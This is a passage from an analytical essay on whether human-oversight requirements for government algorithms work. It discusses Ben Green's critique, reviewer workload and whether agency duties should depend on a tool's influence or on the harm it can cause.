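In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, examined 41 such policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. An oversight requirement that does not work can be worse than none, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's conclusion that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

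Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Wilson and colleagues compare vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They cite a review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. If this holds for police work, a reviewer could become less useful as the software improves.

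But that comparison sets a high standard. Suppose officers alone get 60% of cases right, the software alone gets 80%, and officers using the software get 75%. The combination is less accurate than the software alone but much more accurate than officers alone. An agency may also want human review for other reasons, such as having someone who can listen to an explanation.

The most serious problem with Green's proposal is that it requires evidence about new tools but not about the practices they would replace. Police in England and Wales, for example, never had to prove the accuracy of their domestic abuse predictions, which turned out to be poor. If collecting evidence about rare events such as killings delays a tool for years, victims have to rely on those predictions in the meantime. Green could reply that one flawed program repeats the same error in every police station, while officers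 at least make different mistakes. Comparing each tool with existing practice would partly answer the objection, but an agency would have to run a trial to do so.

Supporters of human review can cite cases where it has a clear effect. Staff at the German passenger information unit rejected more than half of the software's hits in 2025, and the West Point cadets rarely gave a wrong answer because of the AI. On this view, governments should give reviewers enough time, information and authority, and test whether they catch errors.

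These conditions are expensive and easy to lose. If an agency gets 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review, it needs about 167 hours of work, or 24 people on seven-hour shifts. If the alerts double and the staff does not, each alert gets five minutes, and last year's good test results, based on ten minutes per alert, no longer apply. A legal limit on alerts per reviewer would prevent this, but the agency would then have to raise its alert threshold and miss more of the people it is looking for.

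### Duties that depend on influence or harm

Another option is to make an agency's duties depend on how much the software influences decisions, rather than on whether a decision is automated. Suppose one tool advises officers on whether to detain 1,000 people, and its advice raises the share they detain from 5% to 10%. Another tool automatically sends 1,000 people a letter asking for a missing document. A rule that covered only decisions made without a human would apply to the letters but not to the 50 additional detentions. Adding the significant-effect condition from EU data protection law would probably exclude the letters, but it would not extend the rule to the detention tool.

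An influence test would cover the detention tool, and the SCHUFA judgment and the American "principal basis" rule are already steps towards one. But such a test requires measuring the tool's influence, which an agency can do reliably only after it has started using the tool or testing it on real cases. An average can also hide the effect on individuals. In the example, the advice made no difference to most people and was decisive for at least 50, but nobody can identify them, so a detained person could not prove that the software had affected their case. The law could deal with this by giving the same rights to everyone the tool assessed, though many of them would have been treated the same without it.

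A harm test avoids the need to measure influence, because the duties would depend on what could happen to a person. A tool that can lead to detention would need stronger safeguards than one that sends a patrol car down a street. The German court takes a similar approach to number plates, requiring the police to have a weightier purpose for a more serious interference. Janjeva and colleagues describe an experimental approach in which riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Their own list of questions is meant to identify such projects and does not produce a yes-or-no answer.

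The strongest objection to a harm test is that small harms may never trigger the stricter duties. If a face scan has a negligible effect on each person and courts refuse to add the effects together, a whole city could be scanned with almost no safeguards. To avoid this, the test would have to consider how many people a tool affects as well as how badly it affects each one.

High stakes justify more care towards the suspect, but they also make agencies more willing to accept false alarms. Earlier research cited by Janjeva and colleagues found that intelligence analysts tolerate more false alarms when a case is urgent, because missing an attack could be much worse. An agency that grades its own tools could therefore use the same threat to argue for stronger or weaker safeguards.

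A scale can also make illegal conduct look like a matter of degree. In January 2023, the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, criticised describing unlawful failures in data handling as a "high legal risk". A scale can help an agency decide how closely to examine a lawful tool, but an unlawful tool is unacceptable wherever it falls on the scale.
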